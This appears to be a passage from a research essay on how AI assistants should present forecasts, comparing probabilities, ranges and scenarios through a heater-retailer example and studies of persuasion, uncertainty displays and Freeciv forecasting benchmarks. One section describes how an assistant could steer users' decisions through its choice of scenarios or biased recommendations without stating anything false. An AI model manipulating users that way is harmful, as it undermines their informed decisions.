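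Players moved much of the way toward the advice. If a retailer planned to order 1,000 heaters and an assistant recommended 1,800, a weight of 0.65 on the advice would lead to an order of 1,520. That would achieve 65% of the $4,000 average gain from following the advice fully. When players saw both AI recommendations, they gave a weight of 0.37 to the city's AI, 0.28 to the personal one and 0.35 to their own first forecast.

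People may also skip advice when getting it takes effort. In some rounds, players had to type a code within a few seconds to see the personal assistant's advice. They got it in 51% of rounds when the code had four characters and in 25% when it had ten, although the tasks also changed from round to round. Twenty of the 69 players never got the advice in these rounds.

### False precision in each format

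False precision means stating a forecast more exactly than the evidence behind it supports, and each format invites it differently.

A single number without a range doesn't show how uncertain the forecast is. A figure like "1,040 heaters" also looks carefully counted, because people read non-round numbers as exact. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025) explains that a speaker may call 52 "about 50", but calling 50 "52" can mislead. People often use round numbers to signal that they don't know the exact value. A machine's non-round number may only be the output of a calculation, but readers can still take it as a sign of precision.

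Probabilities have the same problem. Suppose the assistant gives a 63.7% chance that demand will exceed 900. It would take the outcomes of about 100,000 independent forecasts to tell whether such events happen 63.7% or 64% of the time, but only about 400 to tell 60% from 65%. False precision is easy to introduce. Schoenegger and colleagues told their better assistant to distinguish only as many degrees of doubt as a problem permits, but then asked it for probabilities to two decimal places.

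Rounding usually does little harm. Rounding a correct probability to the nearest 5% adds at most about 0.0006 to the expected Brier score. For the retailer choosing between 1,000 and 1,800 heaters, it could lower the average profit by at most $2,000, and only when the chance of a cold winter is close to the 15% threshold. Rounding is dangerous for rare disasters, because a 1% chance would become zero.

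Vague words avoid false precision but may convey too little. According to Harvard Kennedy School's *how should policymakers use forecasting*, the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who first studied superforecasters, says that "a distinct possibility" can mean anything from a 20% to an 80% chance. For the heater retailer, any chance of a cold winter in that range would justify ordering 1,800 heaters. But a shop that pays $40 per heater and sells it for $60 needs a chance above 67% to justify ordering the extra 800, so the phrase is too vague for the shop to decide.

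Ranges are falsely precise when they are too narrow, as Chen and colleagues found with language models' forecasts of share returns. Scenarios get their false precision from details such as "a freeze begins on 14 December", which make the story more convincing but less likely.

### When an assistant says how sure it is

Assistants could reduce overreliance by telling people how uncertain an answer is. Recent experiments show that this changes people's behavior but doesn't reliably improve it.

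Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, gave 192 people eight difficult medical questions, each with an answer from a language model. Half the answers were wrong. One group saw only the answers. The others also saw the model's uncertainty, shown as one score for the whole answer, a score for each reasoning step, or red shading on words with high uncertainty. People could check the answers by following links or searching the web.

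| Uncertainty shown | Agreed with the AI | Clicked a link | Final answer correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67% | 56% | 66% |
| One score for the answer | 66% | no significant change | 62% |
| A score for each step | 67% | 32% | 65% |
| Shading on words | 73% | no significant change | 65% |

No display made people significantly more accurate. Shading the words made people agree with the AI more often. Scores for each reasoning step made people check less, perhaps because they took a detailed display of doubts as a check in itself. The single score lowered people's confidence in their own answers but did not change how often they agreed with the AI. In every group, people accepted roughly half of the AI's wrong answers.

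One likely reason is that the scores were poor. Villavicencio and colleagues deliberately used ordinary methods, which often assign high confidence to wrong answers. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) found that a language model's stated confidence depends more on how firmly the model has settled on an answer than on whether the answer is right.

Hedged wording can help people judge when an AI is right if the hedges appear where the AI is more likely to be wrong. In *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026), 210 people judged whether an AI had correctly followed an instruction to place a puzzle piece. When the AI's reply was generic, people rated its correctness at 78 out of 100 on average and could not tell right moves from wrong ones. When the reply was hedged, the average rating fell to 56, and people rated right moves 28 points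 higher than wrong ones, about the same gap as when they could see the puzzle board.

An extra version, which the researchers call "self-hedged", sounded just as unsure to readers but produced a gap of only 9 points. Sounding unsure is therefore not enough unless the hedges come more often with wrong answers than with right ones. Only 42 people saw the self-hedged version, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

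How an AI words its uncertainty also matters. Villavicencio and colleagues cite an earlier study in which "I'm not sure, but..." made people rely less on wrong answers, while "there is an uncertainty, but..." worked less well. People may also pay more attention to the AI's reasons than to its stated confidence. In the question-answering experiment of *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), the quality of the AI's explanation substantially affected whether people switched to its answer, but the AI's confidence did not strongly predict whether they switched. A fluent paragraph about polar air may therefore persuade the retailer more than the 20% next to it.

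People can learn to correct for an AI that is always too confident. In *Learning to Trust* (Li and Steyvers, 2026), 200 people judged 50 times whether an AI was right. They saw only its stated confidence and learned the answer after each judgment. At the start, people assumed that an AI claiming 50% confidence would be right about 65% of the time. People judging an overconfident AI improved from 55% accuracy in the first ten rounds to 87% in the last ten. When high confidence instead meant the AI was probably wrong, 44% of people never learned to use the signal.

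The learning took 50 rounds with immediate feedback. A retailer who orders heaters once a year would need 50 years to get as much practice, and would probably change assistants several times during those years.

### Choosing which futures to show

An assistant that writes scenarios has to choose which futures to include, and that choice can determine what people do. Suppose the retailer chooses among orders of 600, 1,000 and 1,800 by picking the one with the smallest maximum regret. If the assistant describes a mild and a normal winter, the retailer will order 1,000. If it describes a normal and a cold one, the retailer will order 1,800. Both answers could be entirely true, but a heater supplier that offers customers a free planning assistant would have a reason to prefer the second answer, because it leads to a larger order.

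*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and almost 19,000 conversations. In most of the experiments, people rated their agreement with a policy before and after discussing it in writing with an AI or a human persuader. The human persuaders included the winners of an online persuasion tournament and 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters moved opinion by 8.3 percentage points compared with a chat on a neutral topic, and the AI moved it by 4.6 points more than the debaters did. The AI was also more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising money for a charity.

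The AI's advantage came mainly from the amount of information it gave. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it.

The AI persuaders in these experiments had instructions to change people's minds, so the results show what AI can do, not what an ordinary assistant does when someone asks for scenarios. The experiments also did not test the choice of scenarios. But an assistant could easily influence people in the same way, by writing a page of plausible detail about a freeze and two lines about a mild winter, without making a false statement. The freight experts who spent a morning on one assigned future tended to move toward the investments that suited it, even though they had colleagues to argue with.

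Point forecasts can also steer people. Liu and Sinchaisri analyse an adviser who knows that the client may consult a personal AI assistant. If the client ignores their own view and averages the two recommendations, an adviser who wants them to order 1,000 heaters and expects the assistant to recommend 1,800 should recommend 200. The adviser may be pursuing the truth or its own interest. When Liu and Sinchaisri tested a version aimed at the truth on their players, the average error fell from 30.3 to 24.9, but the difference was not statistically significant.

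A biased point forecast is easier to detect than a biased choice of scenarios. After a few seasons, a retailer can see that an adviser's forecasts are always too low, but if the adviser leaves out a scenario, there is no similar record to check.

It is also unclear who should decide which futures matter. The LessWrong essay *bloomberg terminals for the rest of us* argues that forecasting works well for answering questions but not for choosing which ones are worth asking. It praises AI 2027, a detailed story published in 2025 about how AI might develop, for making a forecast vivid enough for readers to imagine living through it. Vividness is useful when the story is well chosen, but it doesn't help readers judge whether it is.

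### What people miss when they receive a finished set

Harford compares automated forecasting to having a language model write an essay. However good the essay is, the person who asked for it has not done the thinking that drafting and redrafting require. He applies this to scenario workshops, but it also holds for probabilities, because people who only read a forecast miss a benefit of making one. Tetlock and colleagues found that taking part in forecasting tournaments tends to make people less politically polarised, presumably because good forecasting needs an open mind.

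The newsletter of Forethought, a research organisation, carried a similar exchange about using AI to provide "scenario planning on tap". A reader who had worked in the field objected that the main value often comes from getting the right people together to spend time thinking about the future. If AI did the work, the reader argued, senior officials could lose the skill of imagining different futures and might feel less close to the people who will live in them. The range of options could also shrink, because people with unwritten knowledge would no longer take part. The reader thought organisations would stop paying for training in these methods, which many British civil servants receive.

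The sympathetic reply was that developers should build tools that let people do much more scenario planning, instead of treating scenarios as a product to deliver. The reader agreed with the aim but wondered whether a busy organisation would use the time it saved for more planning.

Neither side offered measurements, and the answer probably differs between organisations. Shell could pay a department to study the future for years, and the American freight workshops took up a day for dozens of experts. If an organisation with those resources replaces its workshop with a finished set of AI scenarios, it loses the discussion. The owner of a shop with six employees would usually have no scenarios at all without the AI, so even an imperfect set may provide a useful idea, such as reserving heaters in case of a freeze.

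Scenarios are not useful just because they are inexpensive. Finished stories made the business students' sales forecasts worse, and the students didn't notice. A small retailer with no colleagues to raise objections is in much the same position.

Part of the exercise doesn't need a workshop. Before it writes anything, the assistant could ask the retailer what would ruin the season and what local competitors are doing. The retailer may then remember that the shop across the road has just closed, which the assistant had no way of knowing.

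## Can an assistant combine probabilities with scenarios?

An assistant can include both scenarios and probabilities in one answer. Scenarios can remind a retailer of dangers such as a freeze or a rival's closure, but they don't show how much to spend on preparing for them. Probabilities help with that decision but don't identify causes or signs to watch for.

### A combined answer for the heaters

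Suppose the retailer asks in September, and the supplier takes orders until the end of October. The assistant could build its answer in five steps:

1. Describe futures that differ in ways that matter to the order. Here they are the mild, normal and cold winters, each with its causes.
2. Attach early signs to each future, meaning things the retailer can observe before the ordering deadline. The main sign of a cold winter is an October weather outlook that predicts one.
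3. Forecast the signs. In this example, the outlook predicts a cold winter one year in three.
4. Forecast what follows: the chance of each winter after each outlook, and the profit from each order in each winter.
5. Recombine the pieces by the law of total probability, under which the overall chance of an event is the average of its chances in the separate cases, weighted by how likely each case is.

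If the chance of a cold winter is 40% after a cold outlook and 10% after any other, the overall chance is

1/3 × 40% + 2/3 × 10% = 20%,

the same as in the original table. The full calculation looks like this:

| October outlook | How often | Mild | Normal | Cold | Average profit from 1,000 | Average profit from 1,800 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicts cold | 1/3 | 20% | 40% | 40% | $77,000 | $97,000 |
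| Anything else | 2/3 | 35% | 55% | 10% | $71,000 | $67,000 |
| All years | | 30% | 50% | 20% | $73,000 | $77,000 |

The extra 800 heaters pay off when the chance of cold is above 15%, so the retailer should order 1,800 after a cold outlook and 1,000 otherwise. That earns about $79,700 a year on average, compared with $77,000 from ordering 1,800 every year.

Waiting for the outlook is therefore worth about $2,700. If the supplier offers a discount of more than that in September for an immediate order of 1,800, the retailer should take it. To give the retailer this figure before the outlook comes out, the assistant has to forecast the outlook as well as explain how to react to it.

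A sign has value only if it can change the decision. If the chance of cold were 25% after a cold outlook and 17.5% after any other, the average would still be 20%, but the retailer would order 1,800 heaters either way. The outlook also has no value to a retailer who can reserve 800 heaters for $3 each, because reserving is better than either plain order whether the chance of cold is 10% or 40%.

The gain depends on the 40% and the 10% being right. If the outlook has no skill, the chance of cold is 20% whatever it predicts, and a retailer who follows it earns about $74,300, which is $2,700 less than ordering 1,800 every year. That loss is as large as the gain from following a good outlook. The Met Office advises against committing resources on the basis of its three-month outlook, which is a reason to take that risk seriously.

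### Which signs are worth watching

A sign is useful if it appears more often before one future than before the others. In the figures above, a cold outlook comes before two-thirds of cold winters but only a quarter of the rest. An event that is equally common before every kind of winter doesn't help the retailer predict which kind is coming, even if it looks dramatic.

Several signs can also share one cause. Suppose gas prices jump in October. If the assistant treats the jump as independent evidence as strong as the outlook, it would raise the chance of cold from 40% to 64%. But if gas traders were reacting to the same outlook, the jump adds no new evidence and the chance is still 40%. A shop that pays $35 for a heater and sells it for $60 needs a chance above 58% to justify ordering the extra 800, so the 64% estimate would lead it to order them by mistake.

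An assistant can help by saying in advance how much each sign would change the probability. If it has already said that a warm first week of October lowers the chance of cold only from 20% to 19%, the retailer is less likely to cut the order because of a warm week.

### The argument for combining the two methods

The best-known case for combining probabilities with scenarios is Scoblic and Tetlock's *A Better Crystal Ball* (*Foreign Affairs*, 2020). They argue that scenarios give policymakers a view that is too broad to act on, while individual forecasts give one that is too narrow. They illustrate the first problem with four RAND scenarios for China in 2050 ("triumphant", "ascendant", "stagnant" and "imploding"), which are hard to cover with a single strategy.

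Forecasters cannot say directly which of the four scenarios will happen. Scoblic and Tetlock concede that even the best forecasters do little better than guessing when they predict three to five years ahead. Forecasters also need questions that a clairvoyant could answer without asking what the words mean, and "Will China threaten American interests?" is too vague for that.

They proposed writing a cluster of short-range questions for each scenario. For a scenario in which China triumphs, they suggested asking whether China would control a disputed island by the end of 2020, whether its economy would grow by more than 10% in 2023, and when its state television would overtake Voice of America among African audiences. No single answer would reveal much about whether the scenario was unfolding. But if the forecasts for a whole cluster rose together, planners would have a reason to adjust their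 plans, possibly before any of the events had happened.

American intelligence agencies had used lists of warning signs, such as large troop manoeuvres, since the 1960s. Scoblic and Tetlock think question clusters are better because their wording leaves no room to argue later about what counts as "large". They also want questions that could disprove a scenario, since people who have imagined a future tend to find evidence for it.

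The idea was expensive in 2020. Four scenarios with ten signs each need forty forecasts, and Alexander notes that a team of superforecasters would cost thousands of dollars and take weeks per problem. An AI forecaster can make each forecast in minutes for a few dollars and repeat it every month.

Six years later, RAND researchers made a similar recommendation about the arrival of AI that can do most economically valuable work. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) tell planners to treat forecasts as "scenario-structuring tools" and to set explicit triggers for reassessing their plans, such as AI systems doing more than half of AI research. They also want forecasts that show how an outcome would change under different policies, because planners can't tell from a 20% chance of an event whether a given action would change that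 chance.

Language models drafted most of that RAND report. Human researchers directed the work, revised it and checked every reference, after finding that the models sometimes cited nonexistent papers.

Sarma and colleagues are wary of "trip wires" that would set off a response automatically. They note that AI systems have already passed several milestones that once seemed remarkable, and policy did not change dramatically after any of them. People find it hard to choose a threshold in advance and then disagree about what crossing it means, so the triggers they propose lead to a review. The retailer can set its order automatically from the October outlook, because the costs are known and there are few possible responses.

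The two works disagree about how much the odds matter. Sarma and colleagues advise planners not to debate precise probabilities but to prepare for scenarios that are plausible, serious and difficult, as defence planners do for a war over Taiwan. This advice is reasonable when preparing means writing a plan, but less helpful when it means buying 800 heaters or choosing which of two expensive preparations to fund. The case for combining probabilities with scenarios still rests on argument, because neither work tested whether people make better decisions when they receive a combined answer.

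### Should scenarios have probabilities at all?

Many scenario planners would reject the fourth and fifth steps of the heater answer, which assign probabilities to the winters themselves. They think there are so many possible futures that people can judge them only as plausible or implausible, and that assigning probabilities defeats the purpose of scenarios, which is to widen people's view.

Climate scientists have publicly debated whether to attach probabilities to scenarios. In May 2001 Schneider called in *Nature* for an assessment of how likely warming was. Two months later Grubler and Nakicenovic (2001), in *Identifying dangers in an uncertain climate*, replied in the same journal that researchers should study every potential outcome and "not try to guess which is likeliest to occur". Nakicenovic was the lead author of the IPCC scenarios that Schneider was criticising.

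Researchers later estimated probabilities. Lempert and colleagues describe some who counted how often different emissions models gave each result, and others who assigned their own probabilities to the main inputs and ran those through a model. The counts are weak evidence of likelihood because they partly depend on which models people chose to build. By 2007 the IPCC reported that probabilistic descriptions of future social and climate conditions were increasingly available.

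The scenarios still have no official probabilities. Van Vuuren and colleagues (2026) have published the set that climate modellers will use for the next IPCC assessment, and Carbon Brief's *The CMIP7 emissions scenarios* describes it as spanning "plausible outcomes". But the new set leaves out the old set's highest emissions path. Hausfather, Peters and Forster, in *On the death of RCP8.5*, quote the explanation that such emissions "have become implausible", partly because of trends in the cost of renewable energy.

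Calling a path implausible is a judgement about its likelihood, without a number. A city planning its sea defences cannot tell whether "implausible" means one chance in twenty or one in ten thousand. So scenario builders who refuse to give probabilities still make a coarse judgement of likelihood when they include some paths and exclude others as implausible.

The change also caused the kind of misreading that Schneider's side feared. President Trump wrote that the UN's climate committee had admitted its projections were "WRONG". But the old projections were conditional forecasts of the warming that would follow from very high emissions, so they can be correct even if nobody ever emits that much.

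Even under the lower top emissions path, warming could still exceed 4°C by 2100 because how the climate system will respond is uncertain, according to the World Climate Research Programme's *cmip7 scenarios explainer*. Choosing an emissions path leaves a wide range of possible temperatures, just as knowing that the winter is cold leaves a range of possible demand for heaters.

### Why a scenario has to be a range

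Scenarios as people usually write them are poorly suited to probabilities, because each added detail makes a scenario less likely. One as exact as "a freeze begins on 14 December, lasts 23 days and pushes gas prices up by 30%" has almost no chance of coming true. Three such scenarios would have a total probability close to zero, so an assistant couldn't use the law of total probability to get an overall forecast from them.

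The Bank of England's policymakers had this problem in April 2026, when they put "weight" on three exact paths for energy prices and inflation. They presumably meant futures that roughly resembled each path, but nobody had said how close a future had to be to a path to count.

An assistant can avoid this by defining each scenario as a range of outcomes and using the story as one example within it. "Cold" could mean that the average temperature from December to February falls within the coldest fifth of past winters. The assistant would then start with a 20% probability for that range, and the long freeze before Christmas would be one example of how such a winter could happen.

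The ranges also must not overlap, and together they must cover everything that could happen. Warm, normal and cold winters meet both requirements for the weather, but they leave out a rival chain's bankruptcy, which could happen in any of them. The assistant can either split each winter into two cases, with and without the bankruptcy, or add a final category for everything else. If the assistant lists "something else" at 5%, the retailer can see that the named scenarios don't cover every possibility.

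### Probabilities that contradict each other

Recombining probabilities works only if they are consistent with each other, and language models often give probabilities that aren't. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026) gives the example of a forecaster that gives a candidate a 40% chance of winning by at least 1% and a 50% chance of winning by at least 5%. Every win by at least 5% is also a win by at least 1%, so the second probability cannot be higher. Such errors are common because users normally ask AI forecasters about each event separately.

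Economists measure the problem by how much money someone could make from it. A gambler could sell a $1 ticket on the 5% win for 50 cents and buy one on the 1% win for 40 cents. Whatever happened in the election, the gambler would keep at least 10 cents. A set of bets that guarantees a profit is called a Dutch book. In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) asked models for the probabilities of many related events built from stock returns, then calculated the largest guaranteed profit. They found substantial incoherence, which grew as the logical links between events became richer. Irrelevant details in the question could increase it tenfold.

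A combined answer includes many linked events and detailed scenarios, which is a reason to estimate the odds before writing the scenarios.

The retailer can check the assistant's estimates by recombining them. Suppose the assistant gives a 40% chance of a cold winter under one outlook and 10% under the other, but answers "30%" when asked directly. If the first two figures, weighted by the probability of each outlook, combine to 20%, at least one of the estimates is wrong, but the arithmetic can't show which. Forcing the numbers to agree may only spread the error, and *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* recommends reconciling the evidence behind each estimate instead.

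Some AI forecasters work out the linked answers together. FutureSearch's user guide, *Forecast Conditional Scenarios*, explains that the company's system forecasts an outcome with and without a condition in a single run to keep the two branches consistent. Consistency is only a minimum, because an assistant that gives a 20% chance of cold after every outlook is consistent but would have missed the $2,700.

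### The weakest link

Most of the figures in the heater answer are conditional forecasts. When the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems in about late 2025, the systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. Alexander reports that they seemed not to fully understand the concept. The experts he spoke to expect gradual improvement rather than a sudden jump. They would not guess whether AI was now better than an average intelligent person at such questions, but thought it was still behind the top superforecasters.

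So although the AI forecasters are nearly as accurate as superforecasters, that accuracy doesn't carry over to a combined answer. An assistant that is excellent at forecasting the October outlook but poor at judging what a cold outlook implies for the winter will give the retailer a poor winter forecast.

AI assistants have little training material for combining probabilities with scenarios. Prediction markets rarely offer conditional questions, partly because they have to refund everyone when the condition isn't met. AI companies still sell conditional forecasts as a standard feature.

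### A conditional forecast is not a causal one

Even a correct conditional forecast can mislead someone choosing an action. Suppose the shop has always ordered 1,800 heaters after a cold outlook and 1,000 after any other. With the odds above, demand averaged 1,240 in years with large orders and 940 in other years. So "if the shop orders 1,800, expect demand of 1,240" is a correct conditional forecast.

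The 300 extra customers come because the weather is colder, not because the retailer ordered more heaters. A retailer who thought the larger order attracted them might order 1,800 heaters every year and lose the benefit of the outlook.

Alexander gives a political example. A forecaster may correctly say that a bad economy is more likely if the Democrats win the next election, because a bad economy under a Republican president would help them win. But a voter wants to know whether electing Democrats would harm the economy. Market prices cannot show this, because traders can only settle bets on what they observe.

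One remedy is to compare cases that differ only in the action. For the heaters, that means comparing large and small orders in years with the same outlook. The shop can't do this from its records, because it never ordered 1,000 after a cold outlook. An AI forecaster can still estimate the missing cases one by one. Ten yes-or-no background factors give 1,024 combinations, which is far too many to ask people to estimate but feasible for an AI. Alexander knows of at least one company that tries something like this, but of no study of how well it works. The method also fails if the forecaster leaves out a factor that matters.

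FutureSearch offers one function for conditions the user does not control and another for choices the user makes, such as which supplier to hire. That is the right distinction, but the guide includes no evidence of how accurate either function is.

Another check, suggested by Hendry and Pretis, is whether the relationships in a model changed when somebody intervened in the past. Before trusting a forecast that a price cut to $80 will bring in 300 customers, the retailer could look at whether competitors matched earlier cuts.

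Forecasting the outcome of each possible action also avoids forecasts that become false because people act on them. If the assistant warns that the shop will run out of heaters, the retailer may order more, which would make the warning false. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) proposes conditional forecasts to solve this problem. For example, "You will run out in a cold winter if you order 1,000" stays true whatever the retailer does.

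### Replaying the world in a strategy game

Nobody can rerun real events to see what a different decision would have led to, but in a computer game a researcher can load a saved position, change one thing and play on. In 2017 IARPA, a research agency for American intelligence, proposed using simulated worlds to score forecasts about such alternatives. The Forecasting Research Institute has now built a test on the same idea, in which several computer-controlled nations compete in Freeciv, a free version of the strategy game *Civilization*.

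Lee, Merrill and Karger (2026), in *ForecastBench-Sim*, distinguish three kinds of question, which the game can answer separately. Take the question of whether a nation will have more than 25 cities by a certain turn:

- For a plain forecast, the researchers play on from the saved position and see how many cities it has.
- For a conditional forecast, such as "if the nation becomes a republic", they look only at games in which that happened by itself.
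- For a causal forecast, they edit the saved game to make the nation a republic, then play on.

Nations that become republics on their own may already be ahead in science, so the conditional and causal answers can differ. The difference between them is the error a decision maker would make by using one in place of the other.

In a larger study with the same title, Lee, Merrill and colleagues (2026) replayed each of eight Freeciv games 1,000 times from the same position to approximate the true probability of each event. Twenty-four models read a report on the position and made forecasts. The researchers then revealed one true fact about what happened later and asked for a new forecast.

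When the fact should have moved the probability by more than five percentage points, the models moved it in the right direction 86% to 94% of the time. But they moved it by the wrong amount, and on average the new forecasts were no better than the old ones. Their typical error was about 34 points. No model beat a simple rule that ignored the fact and based its forecast on how often the same thing happened in the other games. That rule was off by about 25 points.

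The researchers ran the models on their lowest reasoning settings where possible. More reasoning has improved forecasts in other tests, so the best current systems may do better. The models also saw only a summary of each game, while the true probabilities came from the game's full state.

Models did better when the mechanism was simple and the report described it. The same study simulated epidemics in regions of 5,000 people, and models predicted how many would catch the disease if a quarter, half or 90% were vaccinated. All 23 models compared did better than a baseline that ignored the vaccination, and more capable models were generally more accurate.

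*CivWorldBench* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026), by a separate team, tested causal forecasts in Freeciv itself. The team edited saved games in eleven ways, such as adding money to a nation's treasury, and also made placebo edits that should have had little or no effect. Most of the eleven models predicted the direction of a real edit's effect better than chance, but for nine of the eleven, the errors in predicting its size were at least 30% larger than if they had predicted no effect. The models also changed their forecasts as much for the placebos as for the real edits.

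An assistant with the same habit might raise its forecast of heater demand as much after learning that the rival shop had repainted its door as after learning that the shop had closed. Better background knowledge helps. A strong model given tools and a manual of the game's rules scored slightly better than predicting no effect.

The institute has not yet published scores for the same models' conditional and causal forecasts in the same games, so the size of the gap between the two is still unknown. Alexander also points out that the real world is harder to forecast than a game. He hopes the differences between the three kinds of forecast will be similar in both, but nobody has checked this.

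The models set their upper quantiles too low on both Freeciv and historical records of measles in American states. In long-range Freeciv forecasts, outcomes exceeded the models' 75% quantile 56% of the time on average, compared with 25% for a calibrated forecast. For measles, the figure was 82% at twenty weeks. The retailer's order depends on the 85% quantile of demand, so an assistant with the same fault would leave the shop short of heaters in a cold winter, even if it had described that winter well in a scenario.

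## How can one test which format leads to better decisions?

Scenarios usually have no probabilities, so the Brier score can't show whether the retailer is better off with a distribution or with descriptions of three possible winters. Even when both answers are probabilities, the one with the better score doesn't always lead to the better decision.

Suppose the true chance of a cold winter is 20%, and one assistant forecasts 14% while another forecasts 40%. The 14% forecast has the better expected Brier score, 0.164 against 0.200 (lower is better). But a retailer choosing between 1,000 and 1,800 heaters earns more on average from the larger order when the chance of cold is above 15%. A retailer who believes the 14% forecast orders 1,000 and earns $4,000 less on average than one who believes the 40% forecast and orders 1,800, because the true chance is also above 15%.

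### The forecast trap

*The Forecast Trap* (Boettiger 2022) shows, with a simulated fishery of five species, that a model with more accurate forecasts can lead to worse decisions year after year. The manager wants to protect cormorants and also catch bass and herring, but can count only the bass and the cormorants. One model predicts both populations accurately, yet the best policy under that model leads to steady decline and achieves only 38% of the value the manager could have had. A cruder model, which misdescribes how bass depend on herring, makes much worse forecasts but leads to a nearly perfect policy.

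A simpler example with one species shows why. Each year the manager sets a catch limit to get the largest harvest over time. The best policy is to keep the stock at the size where it grows fastest and catch the yearly growth. The table gives the growth curves, calculated from the equations in an earlier draft, *The Forecast Trap* (2021):

| | Stock size where growth peaks | Yearly growth at that size |
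|---|---|---|
| True process | 8 | 1.6 |
| Model 1 | 8 | 8.0 |
| Model 2 | 5 | 1.25 |

Model 1 exaggerates growth fivefold, so its forecasts of next year's stock are very poor. But the decision depends only on the stock size at which growth peaks, and Model 1 gets that right. Model 2 is much closer to the true curve and forecasts far better, but it puts the peak in the wrong place. A manager who trusts Model 2 keeps the stock near 5, where the fish actually add about 0.6 a year.

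Model 2 predicts the small stock and poor catches, so the manager has little reason to suspect a mistake. According to the draft, the manager will conclude that the fishery is unproductive, when overfishing is the cause. Model 2 also predicts growth of only 0.8 at a stock of 8, half the true figure, but a manager who follows it never lets the stock get that large.

In a simulation by Boettiger, learning from experience led a manager to worse results. The manager began 99% sure of Model 1 and updated that belief by comparing each model's forecasts with the observed stock. After one round, the manager was nearly certain of Model 2. Boettiger puts the loss at 58% of the value of simply using Model 1, or 32% when the manager chose among 42 models.

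These simulations show that the trap is possible but not how common it is. The trap would have disappeared if the candidate models had included the true process, because that model would have had both the best forecasts and the best policy. Boettiger recommends considering a wider range of models, sometimes trying actions that none of them recommends, and looking for policies that do acceptably well under many of them. This advice resembles the case for scenarios, which the simulations did not test.

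### Scoring a forecast by the decision it implies

*Evaluating infectious disease forecasts with allocation scoring rules* (Gerding, Reich and colleagues, 2023) describes a general method for tailoring a forecast's score to a decision. The researcher assigns a loss to each possible mistake, finds the action that would be best if the forecast were true, and scores the forecast by the loss from that action once the outcome is known.

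For the heaters, the best order is the 85% quantile of demand, and the forecast's score is the regret from ordering that amount. A forecast with an 85% quantile of 1,000 heaters scores $0 in a normal winter and $68,000 in a cold one.

Gerding and colleagues applied the method to forecasts of COVID-19 hospital admissions in American states, made two weeks ahead. They imagined an official who had to divide 15,000 units of medical supplies among the states. For 3 January 2022, the model with the second-best accuracy score among the ten was third worst at dividing supplies. Its allocation would have left an avoidable shortage of 1,358 units, compared with 669 for the model that divided them best. That model's forecasts were too low, but it better predicted which states would need more than others, which was all the official needed to know to divide the supplies.

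Over 13 weeks the two rankings were broadly similar, with the same four models at the top and the same five at the bottom. General accuracy is therefore a reasonable guide for choosing forecasters who will inform many decisions, though it can mislead about a single decision. Only one of the nine models, a combination of the others' forecasts, did better than dividing supplies in proportion to population.

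Such scores are calculated as if the user followed the forecast perfectly. They can't show whether a retailer would understand an 85% quantile or would do better with a story about a freeze. To find out, researchers have to observe people making decisions.

### Why profits are a poor measure

One could give different formats to different retailers and see who earns more, but luck makes this very slow. An order of 1,800 heaters earns $3,800 more on average than an order of 1,040. The profit from 1,040 has a standard deviation of about $18,900 across winters, and the profit from 1,800 has one of about $41,800. For an 80% chance of detecting the gap at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs

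(1.96 + 0.84)² × (18,900² + 41,800²) / 3,800² ≈ 1,140 decisions.

These decisions must be independent, so 1,140 shops in the same winter would not work. Nearly every shop with the larger order will do better if that winter is cold and worse if it is mild or normal. Comparing both orders in every winter would take fewer winters, but still about 500.

Forecast scores are noisy too. *Foresight Arena* (2026), a test of AI forecasters, calculates that detecting an advantage of 0.02 over the market price takes about 350 questions, and an advantage of 0.01 takes four times as many. Betting profits are noisier still. Yang, Mahns and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-as-a-Prophet*, scored language models on 1,367 events, mostly sports. Of five highlighted models, Grok 4 ranked second on the Brier score but fourth on the returns that bets based on its forecasts would have earned. The margins of error on the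 returns were wide enough that the difference may be luck.

To keep luck out of the results, a test can score each choice by its expected profit under the known odds. An order of 1,040 then scores $73,200 and an order of 1,800 scores $77,000 whatever the weather does, so the $3,800 difference is visible immediately. Similarly, someone who takes an umbrella because a good forecast predicts rain has chosen well even if the day stays dry. Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2024), in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions*, recommend scoring decisions by their expected payoff in experiments generally.

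A trial still needs many participants, because people who see the same format choose differently. Suppose 50% of the retailers who see one format order 1,800 and the rest order 1,000, while only 35% of those who see another format order 1,800. Detecting that difference would take about 170 retailers per group if the trial compares expected profit, and about 41,000 if it compares realised profit.

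### How much of the available value do people capture?

Researchers can know the odds exactly if they simulate the decisions, as LeClerc did with the road-salting task. They can also estimate the odds by replaying a strategy game many times. But they learn little from finding that people earned 95% of the best possible score unless they also know what those people could have earned by ignoring the forecast.

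Wu, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *The Rational Agent Benchmark for Data Visualization*, solve this by imagining a perfectly rational participant in the same experiment. They calculate what this participant would earn on average without seeing the forecast (the baseline) and with it (the benchmark). The difference is the value of the forecast in that experiment. A real group's score is the share of this value it captures.

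In the heater example, suppose each participant faces one of three equally common situations, all with a mean demand of 1,040. In the first, demand is certain to be 1,040; in the second, it is equally likely to be 540 or 1,540; and in the third, it follows the table of winters.

| Participant | Average expected profit |
|---|---|
| Orders 1,040 every time | $75,000 |
| Rational, sees only "1,040" | $79,200 |
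| Rational, sees the full distribution | $82,100 |

A rational participant who sees only "1,040" cannot tell the situations apart, so the best policy is to order 1,540 every time. Seeing the distribution raises the best possible average profit by about $2,900. If a group that sees distributions averages $80,000, it earns 97% of the best possible profit but gains only about 28% of that $2,900.

This distinction changes how one interprets earlier experiments. Wu and colleagues re-examined a study in which people used different displays of bus arrival times to decide when to leave for the stop. The original researchers had reported that with one display, half of all decisions earned more than 95% of the best possible payoff. Wu and colleagues calculated that ignoring the displays and always leaving at the same time would have earned between 90% and 96% of that payoff.

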